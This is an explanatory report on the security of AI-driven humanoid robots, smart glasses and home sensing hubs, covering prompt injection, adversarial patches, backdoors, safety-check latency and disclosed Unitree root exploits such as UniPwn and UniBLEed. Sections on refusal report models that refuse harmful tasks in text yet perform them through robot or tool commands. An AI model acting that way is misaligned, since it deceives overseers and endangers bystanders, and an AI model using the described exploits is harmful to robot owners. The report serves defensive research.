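# Security of humanoid robots, wearables and sensing infrastructure that run AI agents

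## What is an embodied AI agent, and where can it be attacked?

An embodied AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes in data from physical sensors and chooses actions that affect the physical world or a person in it. Examples include a robot that fetches a cup on request, camera glasses that tell their wearer which bottle on the shelf is the cough syrup, and household software that monitors a door camera and controls the lock. Security here means protection against people who try to turn the system against its owner, stop it from working, or extract what its cameras and microphones have recorded. Safety is broader and also covers accidents. A robot walking into a glass door in bad light is an accident, but it becomes a security problem if someone arranged the light to cause the collision.

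### Three kinds of machine

The Chinese company Unitree Robotics sells the G1, a small humanoid robot, mainly to laboratories, universities and software developers. The G1 walks, avoids obstacles and recognises speech, and buyers can program it.

Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which Meta makes with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, have no motors. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) lists a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones, two speakers and a small processor, but no display. The processor handles light work, while models in the cloud do the heavy reasoning. Some rival glasses, such as Xiaomi's, add a second, low-power chip that listens for a wake word while the main one sleeps. Smart glasses act by speaking and, in newer systems, by using connected services on the wearer's behalf. Much of their effect on the world comes from what the wearer does in response,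 such as turning left after hearing directions.

The third kind, sensing infrastructure, has no single body. In a house, for example, a door camera, motion detectors, a thermostat and a lock might all report to one hub, where an AI model reads the reports, answers questions about them and can turn the lock. On a street, the system might use traffic cameras and radio sensors, and the model may only raise an alert for a person to act on. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places a face-recognition door control among the simplest embodied AI systems, because an attacker can target only what it perceives. An attacker has much more to target once a language model reads the door control's output along with everything else in the house.

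Research firms disagree on how many humanoid robots were shipped in 2025. In January, TechNode (2026) reported Omdia's estimate of about 13,000 worldwide, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTECH, all Chinese companies. In June, Fortune (2026) cited a higher Omdia figure for Unitree of more than 5,000. CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) gives about 18,000 for the year, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts robots installed rather than shipped. Shipments are growing. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, which exceeds all of these figures for the whole of 2025. Over 7,000 of them came from Unitree and were mostly G1s, so a flaw in the G1 would affect a large part of the market.

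More than 60% of the robots in that half-year count went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), the newest count, reports over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the year to date, with most of the growth in parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot alone is on track to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. This shift matters for security because any visitor to a theme park can speak to a robot or hold something up to its camera, whereas the people near a robot in a laboratory are mostly staff.

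AI glasses are far more common than humanoid robots. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million pairs in 2025, several hundred for every humanoid robot shipped. TelecomLead's *AI Glass Market Reaches 8.7 mn in 2025 as Meta Leads Market* gives Omdia's worldwide total of 8.7 million, including about 7.4 million from Meta. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that shipments in the first half of 2026 were up 263% on a year earlier. Of those glasses, 96% had no display, so the wearer hears an answer but can't see the image it was based on. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, according to *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* (Lo Nostro, 2026). Sensor networks can't be counted this way because people assemble them from parts they buy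 separately.

### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone hands an office robot a parcel and asks it to take the parcel to room 12. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University, write what happens next as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the request, mₜ is whatever the system remembers or looks up at time t, such as a note from last week that the lift is out of order, and oₜ is the raw sensor readings (camera frames, sound, distances). From these the system builds sₜ, an estimate of the world that includes a corridor, a person two metres ahead and the robot's own position. The model produces reasoning hₜ about this estimate, chooses a plan pₜ (going down the corridor, turning right at the end and stopping at the door), and turns the first step into a command aₜ that the machine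 can execute. The joints and motors move to a new state rₜ₊₁, the world changes with them to xₜ₊₁, and the loop starts again with the camera taking its next picture from a new place.

An embodied agent runs in a loop, so its errors can compound. A slightly wrong image leads to a slightly wrong step, the step changes the camera's viewpoint, and the next image is further off. A program that only labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next.

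Some agents also contain a world model, which predicts the results of a series of actions so that the agent can reject dangerous ones before taking them. The prediction starts from the estimate sₜ, so an attacker who falsifies sₜ can make a dangerous action look harmless and pass the check.

Builders arrange the middle of the chain in two ways. In the older design, a large language model (LLM) or a vision-language model (VLM) writes a plan and then calls prepared skills, such as walking to a point or grasping an object, which conventional control software carries out. A VLM takes images and text and produces text. In the newer design, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, often in short batches called action chunks. Galbot, another Chinese maker, has developed its own VLAs for industrial work, according to Counterpoint Research.

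When a robot writes out a plan, a person or a second program can check it before anything moves, and the robot can do only what its list of skills allows. But if the control software executes every plan it receives without a check, a false memory, a false image or a malicious request can each change how the robot moves. A VLA may never produce a readable plan, so a filter that looks for harmful language has nothing to check, and the defender has to judge the movements themselves. With either design, engineers can add a safety filter, a component between the controller and the motors that alters commands predicted to cause a collision.

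### The parts around the model

An attacker can target an embodied AI agent without targeting its AI model. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes the G1 humanoid as an ecosystem made up of the robot, the phone app and the maker's cloud services. The robot has two computers, and an onboard master service starts and coordinates the other programs.

Those programs exchange messages through middleware, software that links the separate parts of a robot. The G1's middleware is compatible with ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a set of open-source libraries and tools. In ROS 2, one program publishes data such as camera images under a named topic, and any program that needs the data subscribes to that topic. The Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry messaging standard, usually carries the messages. Unless the system checks each publisher's identity, a program that gets onto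 this network can issue movement commands, even if the AI model works as intended.

Language models have also made forged messages more dangerous. A forged message used to affect only the control program that received it. Now, as Liu and colleagues point out, the system may convert the message to text and give it to the model as evidence about the world.

The phone app connects to the G1 over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link that many devices use for first-time setup, and WebRTC, a protocol for live video, sound and data. The cloud side includes a server for MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol common in connected household devices. It also receives telemetry, the data a device sends to its maker's servers about its state and surroundings. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* found that the G1's cloud connections stay open and carry sensor data without the user's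 explicit consent. Through updates, a maker can replace software, and sometimes the AI model itself, on every machine it has sold. Glasses and household hubs have similar apps, radio links, cloud accounts and update channels.

### The vocabulary of attack

A *jailbreak* is wording that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a message, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Physical prompt injection* does this with text in the surroundings, such as a sign or sticker in view of a camera. *Memory poisoning* plants false or malicious material in an agent's stored experience, and the agent may retrieve it in later tasks.

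Other attacks target perception or training. An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that an attacker computes to make a vision model err; to a person it may look like meaningless decoration. *Sensor spoofing* feeds a sensor false light, sound or radio signals so that it gives a false reading, while *jamming* drowns out the real signal. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. It appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model can pass ordinary tests.

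Three more terms come from conventional computer security. *Root access* is full administrative control of a computer. In a *man-in-the-middle attack*, the attacker gets onto the link between two parts of a system and can read or change what passes over it. *Denial of service* makes a machine unavailable, and an attacker can do this to a robot simply by making it freeze.

The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated goal, so for robots it depends heavily on how that goal is defined. Liu and colleagues separate the share of trials in which the plan serves the attacker's goal from the share in which the final state of the physical world does. In a hypothetical case where an attack corrupts 80 plans in 100 but the robot does the damage in only 20, the planning rate is 80% and the execution rate is 20%. The other 60 corrupted plans may have failed because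 an object was out of reach, the robot lacked a skill or a collision check stopped it. Refusal happens at an earlier stage, so a paper that reports only that the model did not refuse has measured neither rate.

### Where the attacker gets in

These names describe how an attack works, but a defender first needs to know where it enters, and the names are a poor guide to that. For example, prompt injection can arrive through a document, a poster or another robot, and a word, an object or a position of the robot's arm can trigger a backdoor.

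Liu and colleagues therefore classify each attack by the first trust boundary it breaks. A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system that has more authority to act, such as when a sensor reading becomes part of a plan or a plan becomes a motor command. An attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can first make part of a system untrustworthy. They record four things about each attack: the first boundary broken, the mechanism, the path through later parts of the system, and the final effect. If a malicious request leads to a bad plan, which then leads to a dangerous movement, the request is the entry point, and the plan and movement are part of the path.

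The survey divides an embodied agent into five layers and twelve surfaces, and applies this scheme to 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences.

| Layer | Attack surface | What the attacker corrupts first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and supply chain | Model, data and supply chain | Training data, model weights or third-party components, before the machine is in use |
| External input | User instruction | The request itself, typed or spoken through the user's own channel |
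| External input | Context and memory | Conversation history, stored memories, retrieved documents, results from tools |
| External input | Physical semantic environment | Signs, screens, labels and QR codes that the sensors read correctly |
| External input | Perception and sensors | The raw image, sound, laser or other signal |
| External input | World state and localisation | The structured estimate: positions of objects, the robot's location, joint readings |
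| Cognition and decision | Reasoning and internal representations | The model's intermediate reasoning or attention |
| Cognition and decision | Planning and goals | The goal, the order of steps, the route |
| Cognition and decision | Action, code, tool and skill interfaces | The commands through which a decision becomes executable |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network and external services | ROS 2 and DDS messages, credentials, cloud connections |
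| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between robots or agents | Messages and shared memory from another machine |
| Physical execution and availability | Execution control and availability | Trajectories, motor commands, stop and freeze functions |

A doubtful case goes under the first surface on this list that the attacker touches directly. A backdoor triggered by a red mug therefore goes under the supply chain, because the attacker planted it there, even though the trigger reaches the model through a camera.

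In the parcel robot example, a notice on the corridor wall tells delivery robots to leave their parcels at the side exit. The camera takes a sharp picture, the software reads the words correctly, and the robot's estimate of the world accurately includes the notice and its words. But the model treats the notice as an order, although only the user has the authority to change the destination. The attack has entered through the physical semantic environment. The plan then changes, the legs carry it out correctly, and the parcel ends up at the side exit.

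Without the notice, an attacker could still make the robot carry the parcel to the same side exit by shining a beam of light into its camera. The image would no longer match the corridor, so the robot would miss its turning. This attack enters through perception and sensors because the image is the first thing to go wrong.

Both attacks leave the parcel in the same place, but they require almost entirely different defenses. To defend against the notice, the robot needs a record of where each piece of information came from and a limit on what that source may change. A better camera would only make the notice easier to read, and a filter for malicious text would not reliably help, because the sentence is harmless in itself and a building manager might well have posted it. The record of sources is useless against the beam, because the image really did come from the robot's own camera. That attack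 calls for a vision model that tolerates disturbed images, or a second sensor to check the camera against.

Li and colleagues, in a survey led from Fudan University, divide the field into five layers according to what a machine can do. From innermost to outermost, these are perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems, meaning those with lasting memory and tools. Each layer adds its own risks to those of the layers inside it. This scheme helps identify what a given product is exposed to, but it is less useful for locating an attack, since adversarial attacks appear in four of the five layers and backdoors in three. Smart glasses also fit it awkwardly, because a pair that keeps a record of its wearer's day and books a taxi belongs in the outermost layer even though it has no limbs.

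The Wuhan rule also has weaknesses. An adversarial patch is a real object that the camera may photograph accurately, and the error arises when the model interprets the picture. Liu and colleagues still file patches under perception and sensors, next to light beams. This makes sense for choosing a defence, but it fits poorly with the idea that the attacker corrupted the raw signal. They concede that assigning surfaces takes judgement, especially with VLAs, where a single model handles perception, reasoning and movement, and an outside observer may have no separate estimate or plan to inspect.

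## How do the threats differ from those to a model in a data centre?

The makers of robots and camera glasses have less control than chatbot providers over who reaches the model and what follows from its output. To misuse a chatbot, a person normally has to open an account, type a request and read the reply. The provider can log and filter the request, close the account and replace the model for every user overnight. Harmful text also does nothing until someone acts on it. But some hosted models, called software agents, can use tools to send email, edit files or move money, and they share several of the problems that people tend to associate with robots.

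### Strangers, buyers and bystanders

Whoever put up the notice that diverted the parcel robot needed no account or password. Anyone who could walk down the corridor could have done it, and the robot's maker might never learn who did.

An attacker can also buy the machine. Outsiders can do little with a hosted model beyond sending it text and reading its replies, but a robot's owner can open the case, copy the software and record the radio traffic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software that turns a language model's answers into movements on Unitree robots in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*. A provider may notice many failed attacks on its hosted model, but nobody else sees an attacker's failed attempts on their own robot. A flaw found in one robot probably exists in every robot running the same software version.

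Fixes also reach robots more slowly. A robot gets a fix only if its maker still writes updates and its owner installs them, so it can go on working for years after its updates stop. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that worn hardware and changed surroundings reduce safety margins that were adequate at the start.

These systems also affect people who never chose to use them. A chatbot's user has at least accepted its terms, but a dinner guest whose conversation is recorded by the host's robot has not agreed to anything, and is also close enough to be hurt by its arm. Liu and colleagues add that collecting less data to protect privacy may leave a safety monitor with less information.

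### Refusing in words and refusing in action

When a chatbot refuses a request in writing, it usually does nothing further. A robot also controls motors, so it can refuse in writing and still carry out the request, in which case the refusal doesn't protect anyone.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models the same five tasks and changed only what the models controlled. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, and another was to put a lithium power bank into a pot of water. When a user asked for written instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. In simulation, refusals fell to 25% when the models wrote code for a two-armed robot and to 19% when they received its camera images and commanded its grippers directly. Six of the models then controlled the grippers of a physical robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three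 of them also controlled its joint angles and refused more often that way, in 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the written requests but did not refuse any task on the physical robot.

Missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals. When the researchers listed the objects, told the models that they controlled a robot and asked only for a plan, the models refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 samples. When the models had the same list and controlled the simulated grippers, they never refused it. The study is small, with one wording per task, and one of the five tasks was to stab a doll, which injures nobody. Even so, the wording or a failure to recognise the objects is unlikely to explain the power bank result.

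A more likely cause is that developers train and test refusal mostly in chat. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) cites evidence that models refuse less when they must produce structured commands instead of prose. Robot software usually requires such commands. The 2024 attack study BadRobot had already described this mismatch between safe language and safe action.

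Training can narrow the gap. In *HazardArena* (2026), a VLA that had practised only safe tasks on a real arm completed 39.6% of matched unsafe instructions. After training that included refusals, it completed 0.4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% before, 47.4% after). The safe-task result matters because a robot that had only become less capable would also complete fewer unsafe tasks.

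A robot can move unsafely even when its model behaves well, because separate software executes the movement. Huang and colleagues distinguish what the user intends from how the large model interprets it and how the software that executes the movement interprets it. In one of their cases, the large model reduced an oversized movement to a safe value when the user asked for it directly. When the same oversized value appeared in program code that the user had requested, the model treated it as text, but the software recognised it as a command and carried it out. A harmless coding request made a Unitree G1 throw a punch in the same way. Across four commercial robots and 133,400 test runs, the researchers looked for wording that caused movement without openly requesting it. On the G1, they found such wording for 94.1% of the available actions.

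### Small errors that add up

Many VLAs describe each movement relative to the last position, such as two centimetres left, then one down. An attacker who adds a small error to every movement therefore displaces the robot's hand by the sum of the errors. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1 mm error per action, which adds up to 5 cm over a batch of 50 actions if the robot doesn't look again until the batch ends.

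Suppose a robot arm makes ten movements a second, with a hidden drift of 2 mm in each. After ten seconds and 100 movements, it is 200 mm off, enough to miss a cup and hit the person holding it. If the arm checks its position after every movement and removes half of the error, the error after each movement follows eₙ₊₁ = eₙ/2 + 2 and settles at 4 mm. If it checks only once a second but corrects the whole error each time, the error peaks at 20 mm.

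Feedback helps only if it is accurate, and an attacker who has falsified the camera image can make the arm "correct" itself towards the wrong place. Even a small error in the image can be enough. *VLAGuard* (2026) notes that a robot may still know what an object is but fail to grasp it because it has lost the object's exact coordinates. Xu and colleagues ran their attack in simulation, so the arithmetic is sound, but the size of the effect on a working robot is less certain.

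Errors can also accumulate even when every movement passes a safety check. Ma and colleagues argue that safety is not compositional, meaning that a series of individually safe steps may end in an unsafe state. A robot could push a pan one centimetre at a time until the pan hangs over the edge of the stove.

### Checks that arrive too late

A chatbot provider can hold back an answer for a second while another model inspects it, and the user will hardly notice. Suppose a robot takes ten actions a second and doesn't wait for its safety check. If the check takes one second, the robot will have carried out the doubtful action and the nine after it before the result arrives. In that time, a hand moving at half a metre a second travels half a metre. Even a slight overrun adds a whole extra action, because a controller accepts new commands only at fixed intervals. *FASTER* (2026) calculates the delay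 from a model's own computing time by dividing that time by the control interval and rounding up. By the same rule, a safety check lasting 1.05 seconds takes up eleven intervals.

Making the robot wait is safer when nothing else is moving. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how delays affect a robot's performance when its target is moving. With the target moving at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target travels one centimetre, cut success on one simulated task from 71.5% to 40.5%, although another task fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. Some tasks suffered because the robot was acting on an outdated image, others because the pauses interrupted a movement that had to be continuous.

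A robot that computes its next batch of actions while carrying out the current one avoids pauses between batches, but it may still act on old images. Wen and colleagues give the average age of the image used to choose an action as (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, where H is the number of actions the robot takes from each batch and L is the computing delay in steps. At ten actions a second, with batches of ten and a delay of one step, the average is 5.5 steps, or just over half a second. Batching accounts for 4.5 of those steps, so a faster computer alone would not fix the problem.

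Robots have little time to spare even without a security check. On the real robot in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a camera image took about 50 milliseconds to reach the program, the model took another 62, and the motors took 15 more to respond. The total of roughly 127 milliseconds is longer than the 100 milliseconds between actions for a robot that acts ten times a second. A check that enforces a simple distance limit can still run in time, but a large model that judges whether an action is sensible is usually too slow to check every movement.

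### Attacks that have to work in a real room

Physical conditions also hinder attackers. Someone attacking a hosted vision model can upload an image with every pixel exactly as computed, but an adversarial patch aimed at a robot must still work after printing and as the lighting, the camera's automatic exposure and the robot's viewpoint change. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same trigger can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another. Attackers compensate by computing a pattern that works on average over many simulated angles and lighting conditions, trading some precision for reliability.

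Patches can still seriously impair real robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18 cm printed square cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The researchers had mounted the square on a rigid support roughly facing the camera, which a passer-by would struggle to do unnoticed. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an attack kept 82% to 83% of its simulated effect on a physical robot, though on only one task. That attack was also stronger when more cameras could see the object, lowering success by 14 to 19 percentage points with one camera and by 31 to 40 with three.

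A robot's joints and control software can reduce the effect of an attack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attributes some of the gap between simulated and physical results to software that smooths the robot's path and to joints that can move in more ways than the task requires, both of which partly compensate for a bad decision. These patch results measure how often the robot failed at its own task, and making it perform a particular harmful action is harder.

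Readable text faces fewer of these obstacles, since cameras and vision models are designed to capture and interpret it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success above 80% in physical tests. Changes in light or angle made little difference, although the letters had to be larger at a distance. However, models don't always obey the text they read. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon and Muthugala, 2026) tested three models, all now old, in 5,670 trials of a sorting task, and found that written text hijacked GPT-4o 27.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4%, but Qwen3-VL-32B only 5.0%.

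Digital attacks are also not always stronger than physical ones. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), patterns designed for the surface of a vehicle succeeded 54% of the time, against 7% for a digital attack. But the digital attack could make only slight changes, spread over the whole image, while the camouflage covered the part of the scene that a driving model attends to most. A digital attacker free to repaint the vehicle in the image would presumably have succeeded more often.

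### How much of this is new?

There is a good case that the threats differ very little. Most known takeovers of commercial robots have used ordinary software flaws in radio links, networks and cloud accounts, which have long-established remedies. Huang and colleagues note that many commercial robots run their large model in the cloud, so any weakness in the hosted model also affects the robot. Even the unwanted punch happened because the software treated text as a command, an error database programmers have guarded against for decades.

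Software agents share other problems that might seem specific to robots. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, list irreversible changes and cascading failures among the risks of agents that have no body. Software agents can also say one thing and do another. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools for work in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Every model sometimes refused a request in its text while making the forbidden tool call, and this still happened 219 times when the instructions stressed safety.

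Ma and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that many failures arise when parts that each work correctly fit together badly, and that neither the flaws of language models nor those of older computer-controlled machinery explain these failures. Their evidence for the mismatch is persuasive, but they overstate the contrast with software when they write that identical inputs to a digital system produce identical outputs. The effect of a command to delete a folder also depends on what the folder contains. The better contrast is that an engineer can copy the folder, try the command and restore the original, but cannot make an exact copy of a kitchen with a child in it or undo a burn.

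Sun and colleagues found that models that refused requests in chat went ahead with them on a robot, with no break-in and little or no adversarial wording. This counts against the strongest form of the sceptics' view, which implies that sound software and a well-behaved hosted model are enough to make a robot safe. The experiment doesn't show that having arms caused the failure, because Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar one in models that had no arms but could also take actions.

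Robots and software agents therefore differ in degree in the word-action gap, exposure to strangers' text and the compounding of errors. Irreversibility is partly a difference of degree too, since a bank transfer may be as final as a broken vase, but bodily injury to a bystander has no close equivalent in a hosted model's direct output. Physical possession separates a robot from a hosted model in kind, though phones and routers have always had that problem. Time is also a difference in kind for most software work, because a file stays where it is while a check runs, whereas a walking humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on someone, so even stopping it safely requires active control.

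Published research can't show which of these matters most in practice. Liu and colleagues at Wuhan collected 58 attack records, of which half involve perception and only six involve middleware, networks or external services. But the team warns that such counts reflect how much attention researchers give each kind of attack rather than how likely it is to happen.

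## How have robots been taken over through radios, networks and cloud accounts?

Few published attacks go through networks and cloud services, but researchers have gained their fullest control over commercial robots this way, without a jailbreak or an adversarial patch. They exploited Bluetooth setup routines, programs that accepted files or messages from anyone on the network, and cloud services that did not check who owned a machine. They demonstrated the attacks on real devices, often ones they had bought. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* quotes an earlier review that found no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid by a real adversary.

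Most of the known cases involve Unitree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, explains that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A long list of Unitree flaws therefore doesn't show that other makers' robots are safer.

### UniPwn and the shared key

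Unitree's security problems were public before anyone broke into its humanoids. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported in April 2025 that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor in the Go1, an older robot dog, that let anyone spy on customers around the world. "Backdoor" here means a hidden way into a machine, not behaviour planted in an AI model. Unitree said, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), that hackers had illegally obtained the management keys for a third-party cloud service that the Go1 used for remote connections. Unitree had already discontinued the Go1, and its later models do not use that service.

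Andreas Makris, who had discovered the Go1 flaw, and Kevin Finisterre published a new attack, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It gave attackers root access to two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) lists a third humanoid, the R1, among the affected robots. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

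The attack used the robots' Wi-Fi setup. A new robot has no internet connection, so its owner's phone sends it the name and password of the home network over BLE. The robots encrypted this exchange, but they all used the same key, which Makris had posted online in July. Anyone with the key could also pass the robots' check on the sender's identity.

Once past that check, an attacker could exploit a *command injection* flaw. The robot inserted the network name and password into an operating system command without first making sure they contained no commands of their own, so part of that text could run as a new command. It ran with root privileges, so the attacker could run anything on the robot.

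The same flaw appeared in robot dogs and humanoids because they share much of their software. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, publishes entries from CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known software flaws. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), all Unitree models run firmware (built-in software) descended from one codebase.

A shared key greatly reduces the work of attacking a fleet. Suppose an attacker spends a month extracting the key from one of a company's 1,000 robots. If all the robots share that key, the attacker can use it to access any of them within Bluetooth range, instead of only the one it came from.

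Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. They also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out.

Exploit Intel's *Andreas Makris* lists G1 firmware before version 1.4.4 as vulnerable, which suggests that 1.4.4 contains the fix. At least one Unitree robot remained vulnerable for longer. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Benn Jordan had run commands on a Unitree dog through its Wi-Fi password. His demonstration doesn't establish whether the newest firmware had the same flaw.

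### More ways in

Fixing the Wi-Fi setup did not protect the other programs on the robots. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more ways to gain root access on the Go2 robot dog, which Laflamme and a colleague had found in seven days of work. One used DDS, the middleware that carries the robot's internal messages. A service on the robot accepted small programs over DDS and ran them as root without checking who had sent them.

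The other route went through the owner's phone. Unitree's Android app stores ready-made blocks of movements, which the dog carries out on request. Laflamme could alter a stored block to make the dog run his own code along with the movements. In both cases he tied the code to a button on the dog's hand controller so he could run it again later.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) also reports that attackers can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates, so they could alter an update and a robot would still accept it. The entry covers all Unitree products as of 26 February 2026. At that time, there was no publicly known way to insert an altered update into the normal update process unnoticed.

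### UniBLEed and the cloud that did not check ownership

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the basic G1. On 27 August 2026 he published two ways to gain root access to it. One starts from the robot's network, and the other, which he called UniBLEed, starts from Bluetooth range.

The network attack exploits the robot's chat assistant, but not its language model. Users can upload documents for the assistant to draw on. The program that saved these documents barely checked their file names, so a file name could make it save a file in a different folder (a *path traversal* flaw). Laflamme used this to put a file in a folder whose contents another service would run as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists two more weaknesses used in the attack: a link that let outsiders send messages to the robot's internal network without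 logging in, and an encryption key that any program on the robot could read.

The Bluetooth attack defeated a better design than the one UniPwn had broken. A stranger nearby could still request the G1's key without pairing, but the robot encrypted the key before sending it, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. However, the cloud would decrypt the key for people other than the robot's owner, so the stranger could still obtain it.

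But Unitree's cloud decrypted the key for any logged-in account, including a free one. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service checked whether the account was valid (authentication) but not whether it owned the robot (authorisation). Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the key gave access to both the Bluetooth connection and the setup of the WebRTC link that carries video and sound.

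With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi setup, where the robot again mishandled a password. This time it wrote the password text into a settings file, which let him make the robot join his own hotspot. He then gained root access with a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. An attacker who controls the excess data can sometimes redirect the program. Operating systems make this harder by placing programs at random positions in memory, but Laflamme found the right position using information obtained through the file-upload flaw.

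The Bluetooth attack received most of the attention, although the network attack has the higher severity score. INCIBE rates the network attack 8.7 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack 7.7 and classes it as highly complex. But these scores don't reflect a robot's location. For example, a G1 on a well-isolated network in a public lobby is more exposed to the Bluetooth attack than to the network attack.

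Reports also differ on which robots are vulnerable. Paganini describes any G1 within Bluetooth range as vulnerable, but the official entries list only the G1 EDU, with firmware up to version 1.5.2, and The Hacker News says it is unconfirmed whether other Unitree robots are affected. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) adds that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, and it lists the affected firmware as versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on one hardware revision. His tests rule out a fault in a single unit, but they don't show that the basic G1 is vulnerable.

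### What root access gives an attacker

Both attacks reach the computer that runs the G1's movement, camera and speakers. Laflamme writes that an attacker with root access could spy through the robot, make it speak, replace the AI models that recognise what it sees, or switch off collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so a collision could badly hurt a child. Laflamme established that he controlled the computer, and these harms could follow from that control.

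At this point, the attacker can bypass even a well-trained AI model and command the motors directly, and can also turn off a safety filter that runs on the same computer.

### How far could a robot worm spread?

A flaw is *wormable* if one compromised machine can attack the next without a person's help. Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable because every Unitree robot has the Bluetooth radio needed to attack its neighbours, and the same key worked on all of them. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so it did not test this claim. Laflamme tested whether UniBLEed was wormable, and one compromised G1 took over another in the same room.

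The test shows that the attack can spread automatically from one robot to another, but not how reliably it would spread among dozens of robots, some of them switched off or running different firmware. The attack can keep spreading only while another vulnerable robot is within range, although Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes the spread as continuing indefinitely. It would end after one step in a laboratory with two G1s. In a warehouse with 50, it might reach all of them and then stop unless someone moved an infected robot to another site.

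With UniBLEed, an infected G1 needed Unitree's cloud to decrypt each new victim's key, so Unitree could stop the worm by changing its own servers. A worm that used the shared UniPwn key could have spread without Unitree's cloud, and stopping it would have meant updating every robot.

### Which flaws has Unitree fixed?

Unitree has made that change to its servers. According to Laflamme's timeline, as quoted by Paganini, the company added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026, before he published the attack. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The check protected every G1 EDU at once, without requiring owners to install anything.

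The flaws on the robot itself can only be fixed with new firmware. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version. On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws but had not said whether its public firmware included them. The newest account, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from 4 December, names version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme, who discovered the flaws, says that Unitree released it on 1 September, but he has not tested it. Version 1.5.5.0 is the best available answer, though the report comes from a small outlet.

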